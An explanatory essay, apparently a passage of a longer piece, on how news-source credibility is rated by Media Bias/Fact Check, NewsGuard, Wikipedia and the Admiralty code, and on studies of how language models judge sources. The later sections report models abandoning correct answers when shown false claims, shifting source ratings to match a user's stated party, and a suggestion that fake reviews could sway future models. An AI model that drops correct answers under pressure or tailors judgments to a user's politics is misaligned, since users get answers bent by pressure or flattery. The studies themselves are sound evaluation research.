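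Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* listed 6,000 sources of high credibility, 1,477 of medium and 3,160 of low in July 2026, so about 14% were medium. It describes a medium source as "hit or miss on facts or not transparent", which combines outlets that make mistakes with outlets that merely conceal who owns them. The middle of the factual scale is larger, with 2,749 sources rated "Mixed". Only 1,365 sources have a lower factual rating, so at least 1,795 of the low-credibility sources are "Mixed" or better on facts. This is possible because any outlet the site classes as questionable, for example for extreme bias or severe lack of transparency, automatically gets low credibility.

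Wikipedia's editors instead rate sources through public discussion. Since 2018, the English-language edition has kept a list of perennial sources, meaning those whose reliability editors have repeatedly debated. Editors class each source as generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated (which generally rules out its use) or blacklisted. The marginal class is for cases with "no consensus, unclear, or additional considerations apply". The editors may have agreed that an outlet is mediocre, failed to agree, or found it good for some purposes and bad for others. An outlet that half of them thought 90% reliable and half thought 50% reliable could end up in the same class as one that all of them thought 70% reliable.

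Intelligence services rate some of these things separately. The Admiralty code, which NATO members use, gives every report a letter for its source and a number for its information. The letters run from A, for a source with a history of complete reliability, to E, for one with a history of invalid information. The numbers run from 1, for information that other evidence confirms, to 5, for improbable information. Analysts are supposed to choose the letter and number independently, so a report from a reliable source can still be rated improbable.

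Under this code, the regional news site might get a C, and its claim about 1931 a 5, because the claim conflicts with what the model knows. Grading the source and the claim separately resembles separating the likelihood ratio from the prior in Bayes' theorem, although the code has no formula for turning C5 into a probability. The code also has an F for a source with too little history to judge and a 6 for information that nobody can evaluate. An unknown forum poster gets an F rather than a C. A rater who had to score that poster from 0 to 100 might well choose 50, which would hide the difference between a mediocre source and an unknown one.

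### Whether the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser et al., 2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 web domains. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of them, Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216, and Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts have politically balanced views, 283. Eight professional fact-checkers had rated how much they trusted 60 domains. The fifth set merged existing lists of problematic sites and contained 4,767 domains. The sixth, the Iffy index, listed 1,388 unreliable sites.

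Lin and colleagues converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair of sets. The coefficients ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They conclude that experts generally agree on which domains are better than others. This is good evidence of agreement, but the six sets are not all independent. The Iffy index consists of sites to which Media Bias/Fact Check gave low credibility, so those two agree partly because one is drawn from the other.

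They then combined the ratings into one score. Since no rater had covered every domain, they first used a machine-learning model to estimate the missing ratings from the available ones. They produced several completed data sets this way and kept the one in which the raters agreed most on average. That choice favours agreement in the composite, though the correlations above come from the original ratings. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of ratings that captures as much of their variation as possible. This sum, called PC1, captured 68% of the variance. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Natural News, a site that promotes conspiracy theories, 0.00. The published score omits NewsGuard's ratings because the company doesn't allow others to publish them in aggregates, but including them gave very similar results.

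Lin and colleagues report no separate figure for agreement in the middle of the scale, and the overall correlations don't show it. Suppose two raters agree only on which half of all sites is good. Each rates the good sites about 0.8 and the bad ones about 0.2, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Their ratings will have a correlation of 0.90, higher than for any of the six sets, even though their ratings within each half are uncorrelated. A high correlation over the whole scale can therefore occur with very poor agreement about which of two middling outlets is better.

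The published examples suggest that outlets with similar middling scores can differ in how much their raters agree. Fox News has a composite score of 0.53 and Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, has 0.54. The five graded ratings of Fox News all lie between 0.48 and 0.61, so those raters agree that it is middling. The published ratings of Common Dreams range from 0.03, from the fact-checkers, to 0.75, from Media Bias/Fact Check, so its composite score is a compromise between raters who disagree. Part of the spread comes from differences between the scales, since the fact-checkers put 80% of their domains below 0.60 and Ad Fontes Media puts only 29% of its own there. A dozen selected examples also can't establish that disagreement is generally greater in the middle of the scale.

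Wikipedia's list diverges in a similar way. Lin and colleagues name the Daily Caller (0.47) and MSNBC (0.59) as examples of medium quality. Wikipedia's editors have deprecated the Daily Caller but class MSNBC, now called MS NOW, as generally reliable.

### How research discards the middle

Researchers who need to know whether millions of articles are true often give all of an outlet's articles the same label, because checking each one takes too long. This causes more errors for middling outlets. Labelling every article accurate mislabels 5% of them if 95% are accurate, but 30% if only 70% are. Nørregaard and colleagues, who gathered 713,534 articles from 194 outlets along with ratings from eight assessment sites, suggested that machine-learning researchers could include articles from outlets of uncertain veracity without labels. An algorithm could then learn from the articles' language without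 treating the outlet's reputation as the truth about each one.

Other researchers leave such outlets out of the comparison. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy*, studied more than 30 million tweets about vaccines in French, German and Italian. They found that the NewsGuard scores of the linked websites tended to be bimodal, with one peak at low scores and another at high ones. They therefore labelled outlets with scores up to 30 as low credibility and those with scores of 60 or more as high credibility, and placed outlets between 30 and 60 in neither class.

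This was a cautious choice for a study of clearly good and clearly bad sources. The plotted distribution counts tweets rather than outlets, so a few heavily shared sites could produce both peaks even if middling outlets are common. Two peaks also make averages misleading. Nogara and colleagues report an average daily rating of 61 for the French tweets. A single outlet with that rating would fall just inside NewsGuard's "Credible with Exceptions" band, but the average could come almost entirely from links to outlets rated near 90 and near 20.

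Dividing the scale in two keeps every outlet but still leaves no class for the middle. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* classifies a domain as unreliable if its NewsGuard score is below 60 and as reliable otherwise. Sites scoring 59 and 60 therefore fall into opposite classes, and a site scoring 60 counts the same as one scoring 100.

Ashkinaze and colleagues used Lin's composite score to choose the 132 news sites for their experiment on language models, half scoring above 0.7 and half below. MSNBC, Fox News and Natural News would all fall in the lower half. But the researchers measured source discernment with each site's exact score rather than just the two classes, so their experiment can detect whether a model distinguishes a middling site from a terrible one.

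Leaving out the middle matters because some of these outlets have many readers. Nørregaard and colleagues describe the Drudge Report as known for information of mixed veracity, and they noted that it ranked 41st in the United States by internet traffic when they wrote. Only 4% of its visits came through social media, so a study of shared links would miss most of its audience.

### What a middling score can hide

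For the bridge, what matters is how reliable the news site is on claims like this one. With the same prior as before and errors spread evenly over the wrong years, its article should have these effects:

| Reliability on this kind of claim | 1931 after the article | 1934 after the article |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4% | 91% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% |
| 70% | 10% | 85% |
| 90% | 31% | 66% |
| 95% | 49% | 49% |

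An outlet with an overall reliability of 70% could belong in any of these rows.

A medium-credibility site may combine excellent pages with nearly worthless ones. Suppose half of a site's articles are copies of news-agency reports, which are right 95% of the time, and half are its own work, which is right 45% of the time. The average is 70%, but an article with an agency credit would make 1931 as probable as 1934, while one of the site's own articles would raise the probability of 1931 to only 4%. If both kinds were right 70% of the time, either would raise it to 10%. Lin and colleagues observe that lower-quality domains often reproduce material from better ones such as the Associated Press, and acknowledge that treating all of a domain's content as equally good is a limitation of domain ratings.

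The problem also exists at the top of the scale. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a later composite partly inspired by Lin's, covers 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries. Science Feedback gave the maximum rating to every university domain it took from a ranking of the world's leading universities. One such domain may contain a careful research paper, a promotional press release and a student's personal page.

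Reliability may also vary by subject. If the regional news site is right 90% of the time about council meetings but only 50% about local history, its article should raise the probability of 1931 to 5%. A site with the opposite strengths could have the same 70% average, but its article should raise the probability to 31%. Wikipedia's editors allow for such differences in many of their entries. They consider the *New York Post* marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on other topics. They also reached a rough consensus that a hate symbol database kept by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, is reliable about whether a symbol exists but not about more complex details such as its history. A single score for the database would be too low for the first kind of question and too high for the second.

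An outlet's reliability can change over time. Wikipedia's editors divide the history of the technology site CNET into three periods. They consider it generally reliable before October 2020, when the company Red Ventures bought it, and have no consensus about the next two years. From November 2022 they consider it generally unreliable, because it had begun to publish AI-generated articles with many errors. An average over the whole period would be too low for its older articles and too high for its newer ones. NewsGuard updates its scores periodically, and Media Bias/Fact Check considers only the last five years of fact checks, so their ratings describe an outlet roughly as it is now, but search results and training text can easily include articles from ten years earlier.

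A middling score can also reflect practices only indirectly connected with accuracy. NewsGuard gives 25 of its 100 points for naming an owner, labelling advertisements, identifying writers and revealing who is in charge (worth 5). An accurate site in a dangerous country may withhold its writers' names for their safety and lose 5 points, which NewsGuard calls a weakness of the system. A small site that published corrections in earlier years could lose 12.5 points for publishing none in the last 12 months, even if it made no mistakes that needed correcting.

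Such practices are still worth scoring. An analyst can check whether a site names its owner without establishing whether its stories are true, and a newsroom that regularly publishes corrections probably takes more care to avoid errors. But the score is then a prediction of accuracy, which can be wrong for a particular outlet.

Finally, an outlet may report accurate facts but select them unfairly. Suppose ten politicians from each of two parties are convicted of corruption, and a partisan site reports only the ten convictions in the rival party. Each story is true, but a reader who used the site to compare the parties would conclude that only one of them was corrupt. Media Bias/Fact Check includes one-sidedness in its factual score and deducts further points for political bias in its credibility rating. An outlet can therefore get a middling score either for unreliable facts or for one-sided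 selection of accurate ones. Only unreliable facts should count against the outlet when a reader wants to know something like the year a bridge opened.

### The charge of political bias

Raters who judge selection and framing can be accused of bias themselves. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, reports that several right-of-centre critics have accused NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers over conservative outlets, which NewsGuard denies. The Media Research Center, another conservative group, has called Wikipedia's list a blacklist with a bias against conservative outlets. Critics of Media Bias/Fact Check point to its low-credibility class, which includes 1,231 right-leaning sources and 527 left-leaning ones.

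NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical: there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections, for example. It also invites publishers to respond before it fails them on a criterion, and publishes their complaints. The argument that the criteria are apolitical is strong for those about corrections, ownership and advertising. It is weaker for the 22-point criterion, which requires analysts to judge whether a false claim concerns an important topic and whether missing context makes a story egregiously misleading. Analysts with different politics could apply the same rule and reach different verdicts.

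Media Bias/Fact Check attributes the imbalance in its ratings to the outlets it reviews. It says that users submit more right-leaning sites and that it has documented more than 1,000 sites from politically connected right-leaning networks that often imitate local newspapers without original reporting. Its counts fit this explanation. It classes 2,153 sources as right-biased and 939 as left-biased, a ratio of 2.3 to 1, and right-leaning sources outnumber left-leaning ones by the same ratio in the low-credibility class. But the site's reviewers assigned both the political labels and the credibility ratings, so the comparison can't show that they treated similar outlets alike.

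Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility formula penalises partisanship equally on both sides. An outlet rated "Left" or "Right" gets two points fewer than a "Least Biased" outlet with the same factual record. The site says that its ratings are human judgements, that it doesn't claim they are perfectly objective, and that its political scale is still designed mainly for the United States. An outlet's distance from the American political centre can therefore determine whether it counts as a medium-credibility source.

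Agreement among raters doesn't settle the dispute, because they could share a political outlook. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining ratings reduces individual raters' biases but preserves any they share. A better test would be to sample factual claims from left-wing and right-wing outlets with the same score, hide the outlets' names, and have politically mixed teams check the claims. If the scores measured accuracy fairly, claims from the two groups of outlets should have similar error rates. If a chatbot's developer adopted the scores, any bias in them would affect the chatbot's answers to all its users.

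## How models rate and choose sources

A language model can usually give an opinion on whether a news outlet is trustworthy, even if its developer never gave it any scores, because its training text contains many remarks about newspapers and websites. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared such opinions with professional ratings of the same outlets.

The researchers began with 7,715 English-language outlets that NewsGuard had rated, and downloaded the homepages they could still reach. Six models read the text of each homepage and labelled the outlet reliable or unreliable, without being given a definition of either word. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and largest Llama 3.1. All six now have successors. The comparison covers 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard considered 1,188 reliable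 and 1,098 unreliable.

The models classified unreliable outlets much more accurately than reliable ones. Their ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets, depending on the model. But GPT-4o mini rated 32% of the reliable outlets as unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. As a result, NewsGuard considered more than a quarter of the outlets that GPT-4o mini rated unreliable to be reliable. Loru and colleagues suggest that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard considers, such as how an outlet corrects its errors.

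Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated 916 of these outlets as high, medium or low in credibility. The models often matched more than 90% of the high and low ratings, but they differed widely on the medium ones. GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 77%. In an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Llama 3.1 called 66% of them unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them 52 to 48.

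Neither label fits an outlet that is right 70% of the time, so none of these percentages is an error rate. They still matter if a search system filters articles by label. A system that discarded everything GPT-4o mini called unreliable would lose about three quarters of the medium-credibility outlets, including articles that could be strong evidence about something like the year a bridge opened. Gemini's even split isn't necessarily better, because the model may have guessed instead of separating the better medium outlets from the worse ones.

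### Recognising an outlet or reading it

Each model also had to list the homepage words that decided its label. For reliable outlets, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often listed "local news". For unreliable ones, common choices were "trump", "biden" and "deep state". A regional news site would probably benefit from this association, even if it copied its local history carelessly. But a model's explanation may not describe what produced its label, so these lists are weak evidence about the cause.

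A better test was to give the models only the web address, without the homepage. Loru and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves out outlets that belong in a class or includes outlets that don't. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. Both models could therefore reach most of their homepage score without reading anything the outlet had published.

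Loru and colleagues call this "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. The criticism seems too harsh for well-known outlets. A librarian asked about Reuters doesn't need to read its homepage first, because a reputation built on decades of reporting is better evidence than one day's headlines. It is stronger for outlets with an undeserved reputation or none.

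Letting a model read more did not solve the problem. Loru and colleagues built a system with Gemini 2.0 Flash that chose five of six criteria, downloaded an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, scored the outlet on each criterion and then gave a verdict. Fifty Italian speakers followed the same procedure. Of the 27 Italian outlets that both judged, the system rejected all the unreliable ones, but also 77% of those the participants considered reliable.

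The participants are a poor standard because their verdicts hardly agreed with NewsGuard's, but the system also had trouble with outlets that NewsGuard rated reliable. It usually ranked openness about ownership among its three most important criteria, while the participants often put it last and paid more attention to emotional language and professional writing. This ranking can count against an accurate outlet that conceals its owner.

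### Outlets a model doesn't know

Loru and colleagues gave the models no option to mark an outlet as unknown. Yang and Menczer (2023) included one in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. In the February 2025 revision, they tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model received only a site's domain name and rated its credibility from 0 to 1, or returned −1 if the site was unknown to it. Like the F in the Admiralty code, the −1 separates an unknown source from a mediocre one.

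The researchers asked nine models to rate 7,523 sites from Lin and colleagues' composite list. Only 3,077 (41%) received a rating from all nine. The models rated popular sites more often than obscure ones, and each company's larger models declined to give a rating more often than its smaller ones.

Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that smaller models more often confused a site with another organisation or rated a site they had failed to identify. For example, aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, but five of the nine models identified it as the Animal Legal Defense Fund and rated it 0.8 or 1. OpenAI's o1-mini attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and rated it 0.7. The other three models returned −1, the correct answer for a model that could not identify the site.

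Prama and Islam (2025) found the same difference between larger and smaller models when nine models rated the 20 most popular news outlets in Bangladesh. An outlet can therefore be well known in its own country and still be too obscure for a large model to rate. A large model would probably have declined to rate the regional news site in the bridge example, and a small one might have given it the rating of a similarly named newspaper.

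Yang and Menczer compared the models' ratings with Lin's composite expert scores for the 3,077 sites that every model rated. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.50 between a model and the experts and 0.79 between two models.

If two models agreed only because each partly followed the experts' ordering, the correlation between their ratings would be roughly 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Most of their agreement must therefore come from something else. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, much of which they probably share. If so, agreement among nine models is weaker evidence about an outlet than agreement among nine independent reviewers. Someone could also publish fake reviews of news sites to influence future models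 that learn from them.

The study does not report a separate result for medium-credibility outlets, and a correlation of 0.50 over the whole scale gives no reason to trust a model's preference for one such outlet over another.

### Errors that follow political leaning

Both studies found that the models' disagreements with professional ratings depended on an outlet's politics. Loru and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 40 outlets for each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard verdict. All six models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centre or left-leaning ones. The researchers attribute this to the training text, where extremist language and misinformation often occur together, so the models can misjudge a legitimate conservative outlet that uses some of the same vocabulary.

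Yang and Menczer examined 2,683 American sites and inferred each site's political leaning from how often Democrats and Republicans had shared it on Twitter. They subtracted the expert rating of each site from the model's rating and compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. All nine models except GPT-4 Turbo and o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites by this measure. Random noise in the models' ratings is unlikely to explain this, because left-leaning sites had higher expert ratings and noise would tend to pull the models' ratings of them down towards the average.

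The researchers could also change the ratings with a single sentence in the prompt. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when told that they identified as Republicans, and all except o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites when told that they identified as Democrats. The models' ratings were closer to the experts' when they were told to identify as Independents than when they were given either party role or no role. A chatbot that adapts to its users' politics might therefore rate the same partisan outlet differently for two users.

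These results show a bias relative to the professional raters, whom some critics also accuse of favouring the left. The models' actual bias is larger than measured if those critics are right, and smaller if the raters are too generous to right-wing outlets.

### Where the rating sits in the model

An outlet's name may also affect how a model judges a page it is reading. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested this with vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral articles, on subjects such as a reservoir and a telescope, with one of eight outlet names at the top of each. They then asked the models to say, yes or no, whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source.

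Liao and Cao recorded the log-odds of a "yes", which is the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a "no". A value of 0 means that both answers are equally likely, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were:

| Outlet named on the page | Log-odds of "yes" | Equivalent probability |
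|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | +6.32 | 99.8% |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 99.7% |
| *The Guardian* | +4.42 | 98.8% |
| BBC | +3.91 | 98.0% |
| *Daily Mail* | +1.48 | 81% |
| *Daily Mirror* | +1.06 | 74% |
| *The Sun* | −0.66 | 34% |
| *National Enquirer* | −4.59 | 1% |

The last column gives the chance that the model answers "yes", so the *Daily Mail*'s 81% is not an estimate of how many of its stories are true. Still, the three British tabloids score well below the quality press and well above the *National Enquirer*, an American gossip tabloid. The model makes graded distinctions that a one-word answer hides, and the experiments that allowed only "reliable" or "unreliable" may have hidden them too.

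The model's order of the tabloids is less convincing, because it ranks the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* and Media Bias/Fact Check does the opposite. Across all eight outlets, the model's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

The four tabloids had a tabloid page layout and the other four outlets had a broadsheet layout, so the design may explain part of the gap between the two groups. The names matter too, since the *Daily Mail* and the *National Enquirer* had the same layout but were still about six points apart. Logos without readable names produced a similar ranking.

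Liao and Cao then varied the sourcing. One version of each article cited named people and public records, and the other presented the same facts with anonymous sources and sensational language. Good sourcing raised the log-odds by a little over 3 points in each group of outlets, which was too little to change most verdicts. Poorly sourced pages from the four reputable outlets still averaged +1.58, and well-sourced pages from the tabloids averaged −1.00. In a regression, the outlet's group had 1.79 times as much influence as the sourcing.

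Liao and Cao regard this as a failure because the model gives more weight to the outlet's name than to the evidence in the article. But they asked about the source, so a good answer should depend mostly on the source. One careful article doesn't make the *National Enquirer* trustworthy. The same result would be more worrying if they had asked whether the article's claims were true. The model was able to assess the sourcing, since the outlet's name made almost no difference when they asked whether the article cited specific sources.

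The balance between name and sourcing varied greatly across the seven models, with ratios from 0.44 in SmolVLM-2B to 3.44 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The name had more influence in five of them. An individual author's name had less influence than the sourcing in every model, but other information about authorship can matter more. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a study in which models judged identical texts differently when told who had written them. The models were strongly biased against Chinese authorship and generally trusted humans more than other AI systems. A model may have no associations with a reporter's name but many with a nationality, learned from its training text.

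Liao and Cao used activation patching to find where in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the outlet's name affects the answer. The model processes its input in 28 successive layers, each of which passes lists of numbers to the next. The researchers ran it on a page with the *Daily Mail*'s name and saved each layer's numbers at the last position of the input, from which the model produces its answer. They then ran it on the same article with the *National Enquirer*'s name, replaced one layer's numbers at that position with the saved ones, and measured how far the answer moved towards the *Daily Mail*'s. A transfer of 0 means the answer did not move, and a transfer of 1 means it moved the whole way.

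Replacing the numbers had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers. The transfer jumped to 0.37 at layer 19, and by layer 21 it was large enough to turn a "no" into a "yes". In InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family, the effect appeared at about the same relative depth. Liao and Cao conclude that the model forms its judgment of credibility in layers 19 to 21. The experiment supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the judgment reaches the last position in those layers. The model could have formed it earlier, at the position of the outlet's name, and copied it later.

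The researchers also found a pattern in layer 20 that corresponded to low credibility. When they added this pattern to the model's internal numbers for the reputable outlets, the influence of the outlet's name fell by 41%, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the name's influence by 89%. Both methods weaken the influence of all outlet names rather than correcting a particular mistake, such as the high rating of the *Daily Mail*.

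The main limitation is that the researchers used eight famous English-language outlets, which they had sorted into a high and a low group beforehand. The layer-20 pattern also worked on seven other outlets, including the American broadcaster NPR and the conspiracy site InfoWars, at 61% of its original strength. But those are well known too, so the results don't show how a model responds to the name of an obscure regional news site.

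### Which sources models select

A model's rating of an outlet doesn't show whether the model would use it in an answer. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked four models with web search to assess 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked, and recorded the sources the models cited. GPT-4o Search gave at least one link in 64% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini Search in 63%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave links in only 14 answers and its reasoning version in none, so the analysis of sources covers only the two OpenAI models.

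These two models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government sites. In 46% of its answers, GPT-4o Search linked to the PolitiFact article that had assessed the claim. DeVerna and colleagues matched each cited domain to its NewsGuard score and to a measure of political leaning based on who had shared it on Twitter. The models tended to cite left-leaning sources with high NewsGuard scores. The pattern remained when the researchers left out PolitiFact, which has a score of 100 and leans slightly left, and when they replaced NewsGuard's scores with Lin's.

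The high scores are encouraging, but good sources were unusually easy to find because a professional fact-checker had already written about every claim. Such a page may not exist for a question about, say, a bridge in a small town. The analysis also includes only domains with both a NewsGuard score and a political score, which leaves out many of the obscure sites and forums that a model might cite for lack of anything better. DeVerna and colleagues do not settle whether the political tilt comes from the model, the search engine that supplied the pages, or a real difference in accuracy between left-leaning and right-leaning sources.

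Controlled experiments can separate a model's preferences from those of a search engine by giving the model a fixed set of items to choose from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied these preferences in twelve models, with a focus on agents, systems that search, select and act on a user's behalf. In its experiments, a source's identity could strongly influence a model's decision and sometimes completely cancelled the effect of the content. The preferences varied with the model, the task and the way the source was presented, so a developer can't safely infer them from a list of ratings. They also tended to be stronger in larger models.

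Khan and colleagues reported that simple instructions often failed to remove these preferences. Liao and Cao achieved an 89% reduction with a one-sentence instruction, but only in a single small model answering a yes/no question. A developer would have to test such an instruction on the actual model and task.

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are undesirable. Some surely are not, since an agent that prefers Reuters to a hoax site serves its user well. But the same kind of preference would do harm if it led an agent to choose a famous newspaper's passing mention of a council vote over a full report from a regional site whose journalist attended.

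Assistants have also relied on sources that they should have discounted. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, recommended that people eat rocks. Yang and Menczer recount that Google blamed low-quality web sources for such answers. A plausibility check alone could have stopped this advice, because almost any reader would recognise it as absurd. The invented disease bixonimania, which chatbots repeated from a preprint server, was less obviously false.

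Leaked instructions for several chatbots suggest that their developers tell them to consider the quality and credibility of sources when they search. The companies have not confirmed that these documents are genuine, and Yang and Menczer note that it is unclear how a model follows such an instruction. The instruction probably works worst on subjects with little good material, because searches then return mostly obscure sites, which models have the least information about.

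## What happens when a source contradicts what the model knows

In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou introduced ClashEval, which tests when models give up their own answers for retrieved values that are wrong by varying amounts. Later experiments, which also varied who made the claim, found that many models abandon correct answers too easily and that most rely somewhat more on a document than on a user. The reliability of a named news site makes almost no difference to how much a model changes its answer. The experiments also found that a model's answer is a poor guide to how readily it will change that answer when given more evidence.

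### An experiment with 132 news sites

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether a news site's reliability affects how much a model changes its answer. In the basic version, the model had to reply with only a number, both before and after it was shown an answer attributed to the site. That answer was either the true value or a fixed multiple of it. They ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models.

Of the 4,248 questions, 2,000 come from existing sets of trivia and common-sense questions, and 248 are real search queries whose answers the researchers looked up. They generated the other 2,000 from World Bank statistics and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. One asks what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973, a figure a model is unlikely to have memorised. The researchers left out questions whose answers are dates, because doubling a year gives an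 absurd claim.

To separate a site's reliability from its fame, the researchers picked 22 sites for each combination of two levels of reliability and three levels of popularity. They judged the models by three principles, which they call axioms. Source discernment means that a model should change its answer more for better sources, and truth discernment means that it should change its answer more for claims closer to the truth. Correct defence means that a model whose first answer is right should keep it when a source contradicts it.

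To measure the first two, they calculated an update and an improvement for every trial. P₁ is the model's first answer, P₂ its second, C the claim, T the truth and R the site's reliability score:

update: Δ = |P₁ − P₂|

improvement: I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

source discernment = ρ(Δ, R)

truth discernment = ρ(Δ, I)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over many trials and ranges from −1 to 1. Correct defence is the share of trials in which a model keeps a correct first answer after being given a false claim.

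Suppose a bridge is 240 metres long, and a model's first answer is 200. The researchers tell it that the regional news site gives 120, and the model changes its answer to 160. The update is |200 − 160| = 40. The improvement is |200 − 240| − |120 − 240| = 40 − 120 = −80, because the claim is 80 metres further from the truth than the model's first answer. The model moved halfway to the claim when it should have moved little or not at all.

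The same formulas show how a completely credulous model would score. The table gives the five possible claims about this bridge and the update of a model that adopts each one:

| Claim | Improvement | Update if the model adopts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m (a third of the truth) | −120 | 120 |
| 120 m (half) | −80 | 80 |
| 240 m (true) | +40 | 40 |
| 480 m (double) | −200 | 280 |
| 720 m (triple) | −440 | 520 |

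This model changes its answer more when a claim is less accurate, so its truth discernment is −1. If a model's first answers are roughly right, then a score near zero means it resists the most exaggerated claims to some extent. Ashkinaze and colleagues call zero "chance", which makes such a model sound more gullible than it is.

### What the 13 models did

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
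|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
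| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |

The models vary widely in how often they abandon correct answers. GPT-5 abandoned about one in twelve of its correct answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned almost half. Claude's negative truth discernment is also consistent with a model that often shifts far towards exaggerated claims.

All 13 models score between 0.02 and 0.06 on source discernment. Even a model that weighed sources perfectly would score well below 1 on this correlation, because the size of an update also depends on the question. Whatever the source, a model moves by millions when it revises a country's population and by a few units when it revises a teacher-to-pupil ratio. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of trials with the same question and the same distortion of the truth, which removes this problem. Counting ties as half,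 every model had a 51% or 52% chance of moving further for the more reliable site. A model that ignored the site's name would have scored 50%.

Popularity had more influence than reliability, although both effects were tiny. Across the models, the correlation with update was 0.07 for popularity and 0.03 for reliability. The researchers suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. If so, a popular tabloid would have a small advantage over a little-known but careful regional news site.

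Larger and newer models were generally better at judging claims but not at judging sources. The researchers compared four pairs of larger and smaller models and four pairs of newer and older ones. Truth discernment improved in every pair except Qwen2.5, whose larger version did much worse than its smaller one. Source discernment rose significantly in three pairs, but by only 0.02 or 0.03, and it fell by about the same amount from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model recognise an implausible claim, but judging a source requires knowledge of that source, which training may not supply.

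The models' first answers were right in 36.5% of trials. When a false claim followed a correct answer, the models abandoned the correct answer in 28% of cases. When their first answer was wrong, they moved towards the truth in 21.3% of all trials, moved away from it in 22.1%, and kept the wrong answer in 20.1%.

Only about one claim in five in this experiment was true, whichever site supposedly made it, so even claims attributed to the best newspapers were usually false. This design was necessary to separate the effect of the source from that of the claim, but it makes the balance of good and bad changes artificial. With real articles from those newspapers, the same willingness to change an answer would have helped more often, so these figures don't mean that reading the news would do a model as much harm as good.

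More generally, models made the best use of outside claims on subjects they already knew well. The ratio of good changes to bad ones, calculated for each model on each of the five question collections, had a correlation of 0.58 with the accuracy of the model's first answers. Models were also 93% more accurate about countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than about others. Web search is meant to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, but where the gaps are largest, the model has the least knowledge with which to reject a false claim. The opening date of an obscure bridge falls into such a gap, unless the model's 95% confidence is justified.

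### Why the site's name had so little effect

A model might reasonably ignore a site's reputation if it doubts that the site made the claim, since the researchers were only reporting what the site had said. In additional trials, they therefore told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini either that they had searched the web and verified the site's answer themselves or that they had found the answer in a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04 and did not differ significantly from the trials with the original wording. Doubt about second-hand reports is therefore unlikely to explain the result, at least for these two smaller models.

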